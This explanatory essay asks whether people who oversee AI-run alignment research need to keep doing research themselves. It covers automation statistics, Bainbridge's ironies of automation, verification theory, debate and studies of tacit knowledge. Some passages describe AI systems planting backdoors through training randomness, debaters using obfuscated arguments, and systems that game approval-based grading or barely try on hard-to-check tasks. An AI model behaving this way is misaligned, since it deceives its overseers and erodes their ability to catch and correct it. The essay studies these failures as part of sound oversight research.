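# Does overseeing AI alignment research require the skills to produce it?

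## Why hands-on skill in alignment research is in question

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend and to find out when they do not. Researchers test models for deception, study the computations inside them, design training methods, and look for ways to supervise systems whose knowledge may come to exceed their supervisors'. A few years ago, researchers wrote the code and ran the experiments themselves. Much of that work is now done by AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little help. Researchers now spend more of their time telling agents what to do and deciding whether to believe the results.

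People disagree about whether someone can still judge research well after they stop doing it. If judgement depends on practice, people who never run experiments will slowly lose the ability to catch bad ones. If it does not, the time they set aside for practice slows down safety research without improving their judgement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a project that shows the new division of labour between people and AI. Anthropic gave its Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000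 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so someone has to decide how much the 97% matters. That is the job of an overseer, a person who directs, reviews or approves alignment research that AI mostly carries out.

### How much of the work AI now does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. Research staff who answered a poll in March estimated their own gain at closer to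 four times. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the more general point that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speed-up for engineers.

Newer measures are meant to reflect the research itself more closely. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal to track how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic's own figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The 26% figure may be so far below 80% because AI can write most of a project's code while a person still runs the project.

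OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, reports similar findings. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, their total running time had been less than the human total. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a good deal of steering. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Use of agents grew in every phase of research between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

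The most recent evidence comes from METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research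 right now*, nevertheless concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had said it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

These figures cover AI research in general and don't isolate alignment. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which many alignment questions lack, so AI's share of alignment research could well be lower. Staff accounts still make it clear enough that AI is taking on more of the work. One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

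### Producing, judging and practice regimes

Producing research means choosing the question, designing and running the experiments, writing the proofs or code, and drawing the conclusions. Judging research means deciding whether work by someone or something else is sound, and what follows from it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, draw a similar distinction between "execution", which is making a first-pass output, and "evaluation", which is deciding whether that output is correct and fit for use. In most sciences the same people do both, since those who referee papers also write them. When AI agents produce the research, a person can spend a whole career judging it without producing any.

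A practice regime is a rule or routine under which overseers spend part of their time doing research themselves instead of handing it to AI. Nuclear power has a well-developed rule of this kind. In the United States, as Gan and Gan describe, licensed reactor operators lose their active status unless they do the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming, and every licence holder takes an annual operating test. A similar rule for alignment might require each overseer to carry out one small experiment per quarter, from question to write-up, without AI agents.

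Requiring overseers to practice research leaves them less time for review, and this matters more as agents work faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck because people at the company now submit so much more code. Exercises might take less time than live research, and Gan and Gan allow that simulations or designed problems can replace routine production. They add that someone has to check for each task whether the replacement teaches the same thing.

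### The worry since 1983

The case for hands-on practice long predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take control if something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move the process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than normal.

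Knowledge fades too, in Bainbridge's account. People recall best what they use often, and an operator's understanding of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", so operators retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The problem was not obvious in early automated plants because the people watching them had once run such plants by hand. They were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea seemed laughable, giving them a simulator to practice on.

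The discussion of monitoring in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is the part most relevant to research overseers, who seldom have to take over within minutes. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Practice may not solve the problem, since even an operator in perfect practice would be worse at the job than the machine. Bainbridge argues from earlier studies of operators and reports no new experiment, so the paper offers a mechanism but does not establish the size of the effect.

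Several writers applied this argument to AI in 2026. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to people who supervise AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers train models on human approval, so if tired or unpractised overseers approve fluent explanations without checking them, training can reward the models for producing more of them. Their remedies include regular work without AI assistance and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Much of their evidence concerns everyday uses such as essay writing and programming,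 and it is unclear how far it applies to experts judging research.

*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer loses the sense of when an omission is strategic. The article calls for institutions to require structured practice without AI rather than rely on anyone's good intentions.

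Gan and Gan turn the worry into an economic model in which an organisation pays to keep its reviewers skilled while an automated checker also looks for errors. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less of it. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the most informative checker catches 99.3% of errors in normal running, compared with 86.8% for the one with the least informative checker. But the first organisation keeps up no routine practice, and when its checker first fails, it catches only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the other. Rebuilding skill narrows the difference to 6 percentage points within ten periods. These numbers follow from parameters that Gan and Gan chose and don't describe a real team. The model adds to Bainbridge's account by showing that skill can decline without carelessness,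 because the managers foresee the loss and accept it when practice costs more than it saves them.

### Three claims and three conditions

People who take the worry seriously can want very different things from a laboratory. The most demanding claim is that every overseer must keep producing research. The World Economic Forum article comes close to this when it raises the question of whether any given human in the loop could still do the job without the AI. A laboratory that agreed would have everyone who signs off on research practice doing research regularly.

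A more moderate claim is that some overseers, but not all, must keep producing alignment research. On this view, a laboratory or the field as a whole needs a reserve of working researchers whom other overseers can consult and who can step in when the tools fail. Gan and Gan's model fits this view because it tracks an organisation's capability rather than each member's skill.

Finally, one can claim that nobody needs to keep producing alignment research, as long as overseers can still judge it. Anthropic similarly expects that once AI-written code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code entirely and only review it. This forecast doesn't address whether they will stay good at reviewing.

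Choosing between these claims requires care about what "having the skill" means, because the phrase is often used for three different conditions: having done the work in the past, still doing it, and being in close contact with people who do it. A manager who ran experiments for ten years and stopped in 2025 has only past experience. A grant officer who talks to researchers every day may follow the field closely without ever having run an experiment, an ability that sociologists call interactional expertise. Someone who joined a laboratory last month and has only ever directed agents may meet none of the three conditions.

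If past experience is enough to oversee research well, today's overseers don't need to keep practising, and the problem begins with their successors, who may lack that experience. If close contact with practitioners is enough, most overseers can stop producing research, but some people must continue so that there are still human practitioners to talk to. There are signs that such contact is already declining. OpenAI reports that several teams which held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee called each small favour asked of Claude instead of a colleague "a lost bid for human collaboration". The argument that every overseer should keep producing research requires evidence that people who have stopped judge it less well, even when they have past experience and good contacts.

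### The arguments in brief

People who think hands-on practice is unnecessary often point to skills that have faded without harm. People now use calculators instead of doing mental arithmetic and rarely suffer for it, because calculators are reliable and the important decisions aren't about the arithmetic. Running experiments by hand could turn out to be a similar skill.

People who think overseers need hands-on practice point to tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as an experimenter's sense that a result looks too clean. If people gain this knowledge only by doing the work and lose it when they stop, neither a checklist nor an agent's summary can restore it.

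Another argument is that overseers may lose the ability to produce research, but that this would not matter because checking research is easier than producing it. Many people who could not solve a sudoku can confirm that a finished one is correct. If alignment research is like that, overseers can reliably judge work they could not have done.

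## Theory: is checking research easier than producing it?

The sudoku argument has a precise version in computer science, where theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check that quickly, though finding the evidence may take much longer.

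A list of 40 numbers has 2^40 possible subsets, about 1.1 trillion, because each number is either in or out. Someone looking for a subset that adds up to a given target may have to go through nearly all of them if they try one at a time. Checking a proposed subset takes at most 39 additions and a comparison with the target. A faster search method splits the list in half, writes down the million or so sums that each half can make, and looks for one sum from each half that together equal the target. Even with this method, the search takes roughly twice as long for every two numbers added to the list, while the check grows by at most one addition per number.

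This kind of short proof is usually available only when a subset does hit the target. If none does, a sceptical checker may have to repeat the search. Much of what an overseer wants to know is similarly about whether something is absent. It is easy to show that a program contains a bug once someone has found it, but the claim that it contains none covers every line and every possible input. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which anyone can quickly see is working. Finding out whether it leaks its users' passwords takes longer.

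### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, applied the idea to alignment in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The plan was to have AI systems generate most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it, which Leike expected to be much easier. The formal part of the case is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Leike noted that most computer scientists believe it. Leike also used everyday examples, such as football crowds who can tell who is winning without being able to play, buyers who can compare two phones without being able to build one, and employers who judge their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working.

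For research, Leike pointed to an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the result is less impressive than it sounds, but it is better than chance for about 1% of the effort. The people who review for such conferences mostly write papers of the same kind, so the experiment is evidence that active researchers can judge research in much less time than it takes to produce, but it doesn't show how well people who had stopped doing research would judge it.

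Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a person who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it from scratch. This is a fair point against people who think research by AI is uniquely hopeless to judge. But the argument requires only that other experts can follow the solution, and they may be experts because they do alignment research themselves.

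Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than producing. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements need laboratory equipment to tell whether the pills contain what the label lists, so the market fills up with poor products.

Deliberate deception is a harder case. An AI system could plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone can exploit later, by controlling only the randomness in a model's training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will read the training code and miss the flaw. If the code might be dangerous to run, the reviewer also can't test it by running it. Leike allowed that in such a case rewriting the code could be easier than finding what is wrong with it, but only overseers who can still write the code have that option.

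Leike's later statements put more weight on what the evaluator knows. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), Leike said that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, but not necessarily easy. Leike also described a small preliminary experiment in which people who could not code used AI assistance to look for problems in code. They "didn't even know how to ask the right questions", and Leike concluded that evaluators need some knowledge of the subject.

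In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress on hard tasks without clear success criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. Leike still expected people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, because "it’s our domain of expertise after all". In April 2026 Leike added that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating". Research taste is a sense of which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting. Leike, a leading advocate of the view that evaluating research is easier than producing it, therefore now relies partly on evaluators' expertise, much of which today's evaluators gained by doing research.

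### A program that halts

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a counterexample to the general claim that checking is easier than producing. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, such as a single line that prints a word. But no computer can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

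To prove this, suppose a checker always reached the right verdict. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

Wentworth argues that people get the intuition that checking is easier than producing from NP, which is by definition a class of problems with easily checked solutions. The intuition is therefore based only on cases where checking is easy.

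Readers of the post had two good replies. One commenter argued that an overseer can reject work that is too hard to check. If you ask for a program that halts and get a baffling one, you can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. The commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is barely over six inches, you would need precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. The other reply is that the impossibility result only rules out a single method that works for all programs. An overseer has one program to judge, and if it has no loops, the answer is obvious.

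Both replies work well when the producer is trying to be clear. Wentworth objected that checking gets hard when somebody is looking for cases that will fool the checker, because the checker then never realises that the case was borderline. On this view, peer review seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. Wentworth wrote that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if the penalty for missing an error were death. The commenter who brought up the sand pile answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under those conditions either, and that delegating to AI requires only a decent chance of catching each flaw.

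The same commenter proposed using other AI systems to look for flaws, because people can easily confirm a flaw once someone points it out. There are contests for writing C programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and the commenter found that laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly when told where it is. Another reader objected that you can confirm and fix every reported flaw without learning that none are left. The subset problem has the same asymmetry. It matters for oversight because an overseer who approves a model for release is in effect vouching that it has no serious flaws.

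Sending unclear work back also has drawbacks. Leike accepted that if an AI system's code relies on an intuition that the system cannot justify, overseers should throw the code out even though it might have worked. Reviewers also have to notice that the work is unclear, and a reviewer who no longer knows the subject well may find a good argument and a bad one equally plausible.

### Interactive proofs and debate

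A checker can do far better by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful, untrusted prover, and a false claim has only a tiny chance of being accepted. In a standard example, a colour-blind checker holds two balls that look identical to them, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The checker puts both behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the checker strong evidence that the colours differ, even though the checker cannot see the difference.

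Around 1990, computer scientists proved that a checker of this kind can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more. Computer scientists also proved in the 1990s that a prover can rewrite the evidence for an NP problem so that a checker who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of catching a false claim.

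These theorems would be a very good basis for oversight if research questions fitted them, but the checker needs an exact procedure, in effect a piece of code, for deciding whether an answer is right. The main theorems about a single prover fail when the procedure is a person's judgement, which can be consulted but not written out. Making two provers compete can recover much of what is lost.

Debate uses such a competition. It is one of several methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

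The board game Go shows how this could help a weak judge. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good. But a second copy of the program can play the strongest reply, the first copy can respond, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who could check only NP problems directly can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

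Perfect play is a strong assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. The paper instead looks for proofs that need only one prover, although earlier results about single provers don't carry over directly.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a different weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may present a long argument that contains a mistake. The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake, and then has nothing to show the judge. Leike illustrates this with prime numbers. Fast statistical tests can show that a large number is almost certainly not prime without revealing any number that divides it. If one debater claims that the number is prime, the other may know better but be unable to prove it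 by producing a divisor. Leike answers that the honest debater could explain how the test works, and the judge could accept that as evidence. This is reasonable if the judge can follow the explanation.

Even where debate succeeds, it reduces a big question to a small one that a person must answer correctly. In Go, the small question can be answered by counting, while in alignment it might be whether an experiment on one model is good evidence about another. The theorems assume that the judge can answer the small question, and don't address how the judge acquired that ability or how long it will last.

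### From less effort to lasting skill

This theory is an argument against hands-on practice for overseers only if checking research takes less effort than producing it, checking therefore takes less skill, and overseers will therefore keep that skill without practising.

The claim that checking takes less effort than producing has solid support for a large class of problems, with the exceptions already described, but it doesn't imply that checking takes less skill. Complexity theory measures the number of computational steps, not the skill needed to perform them. In the subset problem, searching through a trillion subsets takes much longer than checking one, but both tasks require the same skill, adding up numbers.

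In other cases checking takes more skill than producing. Spotting a good forgery of a signature takes training, though anyone can sign their own name. A mathematician may need only an afternoon to read a proof that took years to find, but first needs a long education in the same kind of mathematics. The colour-blind checker is the best example of checking without the producer's ability, because they establish a difference in colour without colour vision, but someone who understood the problem still had to design the test.

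Even if checking research takes less skill than producing it, the theory gives no reason to think that people who only check will keep that skill. A checking program will still work in ten years if someone keeps a computer that can run it, but people forget, and how fast they forget depends on memory and practice, which no theorem of computer science covers. Bainbridge expected plant operators who only watched to lose their skills in this way.

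Overseers may still not need to keep producing research, even though this argument for that conclusion fails. Reviewing is practice at checking, and an overseer who reads carefully and talks to good researchers might keep all the skill the job requires. We need evidence about people to know whether they do.

### What an ignorant client can buy

Wentworth has a separate argument about how much an overseer needs to know. It starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth expects similar problems when people hand over thinking they could not have done themselves. They don't know what to ask for and misunderstand what they get. Worst of all, they can't tell that anything has gone wrong, so trying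 again doesn't help. Wentworth's main advice to people who hope to hand alignment research to AI is therefore to learn more about alignment, and even partial knowledge should make them better clients.

The obvious objection is that people often pay for work they couldn't do themselves. One reader of Wentworth's argument suggested that a non-expert can buy anything that meets three conditions: a non-expert can verify the result, some group of experts can achieve it, and the buyer can offer a reward that those experts will believe in and want. John F. Kennedy could not have designed a moon rocket, but he could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon, since everyone would be able to see whether they had landed and come home. Louis XV could have offered plenty of money and status for a smallpox vaccine, but it would not have met the first condition,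 because there was no standard way to test whether a medicine worked in his day.

The reader agreed with Wentworth that nobody could yet verify a solution to alignment, and concluded that if people cannot verify a solution from an AI system, they cannot verify one from other people either, and would fail with or without AI. Wentworth replied that expertise isn't fixed, and that as people understand alignment better, they can verify more and therefore delegate more. By the same reasoning, people whose understanding declines can delegate less.

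It is less clear that every client has to be an expert. Wentworth suggests that non-experts who get good work often do so because the work is fairly standard and other experts notice when a colleague does it badly. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea which treatments should work. A laboratory could similarly keep some working researchers to check on the rest, which fits the moderate claim that some overseers must keep producing research.

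The expertise Wentworth has in mind is knowing how to align systems much smarter than people, which excludes tricks that will stop working as systems improve. Overseers who run a small routine experiment every quarter to stay in practice might therefore be practicing the wrong skills.

### Which alignment research people can check

How much this matters depends on how much alignment research can be verified. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can check it. They can check some of it by experiment and some by formal methods such as mathematical proof. For the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue, with no answer to look up afterwards. Carlsmith gives philosophy, futurism and some political debates as typical examples.

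Formal proof is the kind of work that overseers can most easily check without being able to produce it. Leike imagines a system that proves theorems and an ordinary program that checks each proof automatically. People who rely on the result don't need to be able to find or even read the proof, but they do need to understand what it proves. If the theorem is that a program meets its specification, someone still has to judge whether the specification describes safe behaviour.

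Experiments take more judgement to check, although when the goal is to improve a single number, checking is close to reading off a score. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that several areas of alignment research now have such measures, including the one on which Anthropic's agents scored 97%. A reader objected that this score may not reflect the hard problem that researchers care about. Even when there is a score, an overseer still has to settle disputes like this one.

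More often, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about answering these questions, because physicists and biologists have a good record of settling them with further experiments. Carlsmith expects much alignment research to resemble normal science in this way. The record for conceptual research looks much weaker, since people go on disagreeing about it for generations.

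Some alignment researchers think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, and others think it is irrelevant. Carlsmith takes a position in between, and hopes that automated experimental work can improve the methods for checking conceptual work. But Carlsmith notes that a safety case, an argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual even when it consists of experimental results, because someone has to combine the results into an estimate of risk. The overseer's final decision therefore depends partly on the kind of work where checking is weakest.

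Carlsmith adds that research by AI may be harder to evaluate than research by colleagues. People judge a piece of work both by examining it and by considering how it was produced. If you know that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, you don't have to read their paper as if they were trying to trick you. There is less reason to assume this of an AI system, so you have to rely more on examining the work.

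Extensive help from other AI systems may not make up for a lack of expertise. In a thought experiment about physics rather than alignment, Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowdworkers could evaluate new string theory research, even if someone divided the task into small parts and AI systems debated the issues for them.

Alignment researchers also have trouble checking their conclusions against real outcomes. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely check. Someone trying to make a model more capable can train it and look at its test scores, but nobody can responsibly give a model the means to cause a catastrophe to find out whether it will.

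### Errors that good judges miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Griffin's colleagues Bowkis, Buhl and others focus on work that people tend to judge wrongly. They start from Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the result. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

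Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people easily recognise a picture of a bus even though they struggle to define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their example is the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves, despite having little evidence for it. Doing research did not protect those physicists from the mistake. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected it, but alignment researchers may not get that chance if a mistake of their own leads someone to release a dangerous system.

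One task of this kind is deciding what a measurable result, such as a score on an honesty test, implies about behaviour that nobody can safely measure. Another is combining evidence. Suppose that ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption about how models work, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. A reviewer who reads the papers one by one will not see which case applies, because each paper can be sound given its own assumptions.

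Work that looks crisp can also involve fuzzy choices. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and which results to show. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argued that checking all such choices is impractical for overseers because they arise throughout the research process. Leike replied that most of them "arguably don’t matter that much". Both could be right, and an overseer's skill would then lie largely in recognising the few choices that matter.

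Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research by AI may be harder to spot than errors in research by people, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. The most troubling, which is close to Mitchell and colleagues' worry about training on human approval, is that even alert reviewers miss some errors, and training leaves those errors in place. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) offers some support from experience. It attributes much of the bad behaviour of AI systems at the time to how developers graded hard-to-check tasks in training, and describes systems that barely seemed to try on the tasks that were hardest to check.

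AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do that, so few reviewers would think to check for it. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, which makes their results less independent than results from different people. Agents also produce a lot of research, so reviewers have less time for each piece and more possible connections between pieces to track. A solution for systems far beyond human ability might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

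Hands-on practice might ease some of these problems. An overseer who still builds tests might well notice the telltale file name, because they are used to thinking about what the model under test can access. Repeating an experiment without AI also produces a result that doesn't share the agents' blind spots, which is useful even if the person learns nothing from the exercise. Practice does not help with the volume of research or with arguments beyond human understanding.

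Training on approval is more complicated. If more skilled judges supply the approval, the systems will learn to avoid more kinds of error, and the remaining errors will be ones that even skilled judges overlook. This is an improvement, but the judges still have no way to see what they miss.

Bowkis and colleagues consider ways to improve the judges. Laboratories could select and train them more carefully, design displays that direct them to the important decisions, or organise their deliberations so that they challenge one another. They expect these measures to be insufficient, because human judgement has limits that training won't remove, and they think more elaborate scalable oversight may be necessary. Yet methods that divide a hard question into easier ones will still leave people some fuzzy questions to answer, such as how relevant a given experiment is to the overall risk. Existing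 methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

On this account, skilled judges could be necessary but not enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue from principle and do not estimate how many errors better judges would catch. If better judges caught a third of the errors that now get through, a laboratory would have good reason to want them but would still need something else to deal with the rest.

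## Studies of expertise: what can be learned only by doing?

If catching errors takes skilled judges, laboratories need to know how people get the skill and keep it. The case for hands-on practice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging new research draws on knowledge that nobody can fully write down.
2. People get this knowledge only by doing research.
3. The knowledge fades or goes out of date when they stop.
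4. So overseers who stop doing research will get worse at judging it.

There is good evidence that research depends on unwritten knowledge. Whether people can get that knowledge without doing research is much more disputed.

### Polanyi and Dreyfus

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s, and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists stay upright by steering slightly into each fall, but few could state that rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi also described a German machine for blowing light bulbs. One copy worked well in Germany, while an identical copy in Hungary ran for a year without making a single flawless bulb.

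Another of Polanyi's examples gives less support to the case for practice at producing work, because it shows that tacit knowledge can also come from practice at judging. A medical student looks at X-rays of lungs while a radiologist talks about them, and at first can't see what the radiologist is describing. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see signs of disease. No textbook could have taught this, but the student learned it by judging X-rays alongside experts.

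The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people become experts through bodily practice, as *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) explains. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages from novice to expert. Novices follow explicit rules, while experts have met so many situations that they see what to do without working it out. On this view, an overseer who had only read about experiments would presumably remain close to a novice. Collins objects in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016) that the stages describe some skills but not others, such as balancing on a bicycle.

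Tacit knowledge also matters for judging evidence. Medicine has tried hard to make the assessment of evidence explicit, but Thornton (2006) argues in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* that even research evidence rests on good judgement that nobody can codify. For example, a guideline might tell reviewers to mark down studies with unsuitable control groups, but they would still have to recognise which groups were unsuitable.

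### Lasers and sapphire crystals

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. Published papers described the design, but no group Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Groups also failed when their only informant was a go-between who had never built one. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, though some groups with such a contact still failed.

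Builders struggled partly because they didn't know which details mattered. A circuit diagram showed which parts to connect, but not that some of the wires had to be short. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser could get the lengths right without knowing why the laser worked. Scientists kept other details secret. Collins and Evans recall that those who felt obliged to show competitors their lasers were very careful about what they said. So scientists could have written down some of the missing knowledge if they had noticed it or wanted to share it.

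Collins later studied a measurement of sapphire, which physicists were considering for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They wanted to know its quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibration dies away. In a crystal that vibrates 30,000 times a second and has a Q of 100 million, the vibration takes about 18 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting size. Around 1980, a group in Moscow reported Q values above 100 million. Nobody in the West managed to repeat the result until a team in Glasgow did in 1999.

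The measurement is harder than it sounds. Experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder from a fine thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and time how long the ringing takes to fade. A little friction at the thread ruins the measurement, so they need the right thread with the right amount of grease. One Russian physicist greased the thread by running it over the skin of the face. The Glasgow team learned such techniques from personal contact with the Moscow group, and the contact also gave them more reason to trust the Russian result. Collins suggested that papers should say how long a measurement took to get right, so that others would know how long to keep trying before giving up.

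Both studies are mainly about producing. The laser case is weak evidence about judging, because anyone could see whether a laser worked. The sapphire case is more relevant, because Western groups that got low values had to decide whether the Russians were wrong or their own technique was poor, and they couldn't tell from the published papers.

### The experimenter's regress

Collins called a more severe version of this problem the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. The waves would have had to be far stronger than theory predicted. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were not good enough. A good detector is one that finds the waves if they exist, so to tell which detectors were good, physicists needed to know whether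 the waves existed, which was what the experiments were meant to discover.

By the mid-1970s most physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not have forced them to. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had ordinary good reasons. They had tested detectors with artificial pulses of known energy and found mistakes in Weber's analysis. In one case Weber reported matching signals in data from two laboratories, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the recordings were about four hours apart.

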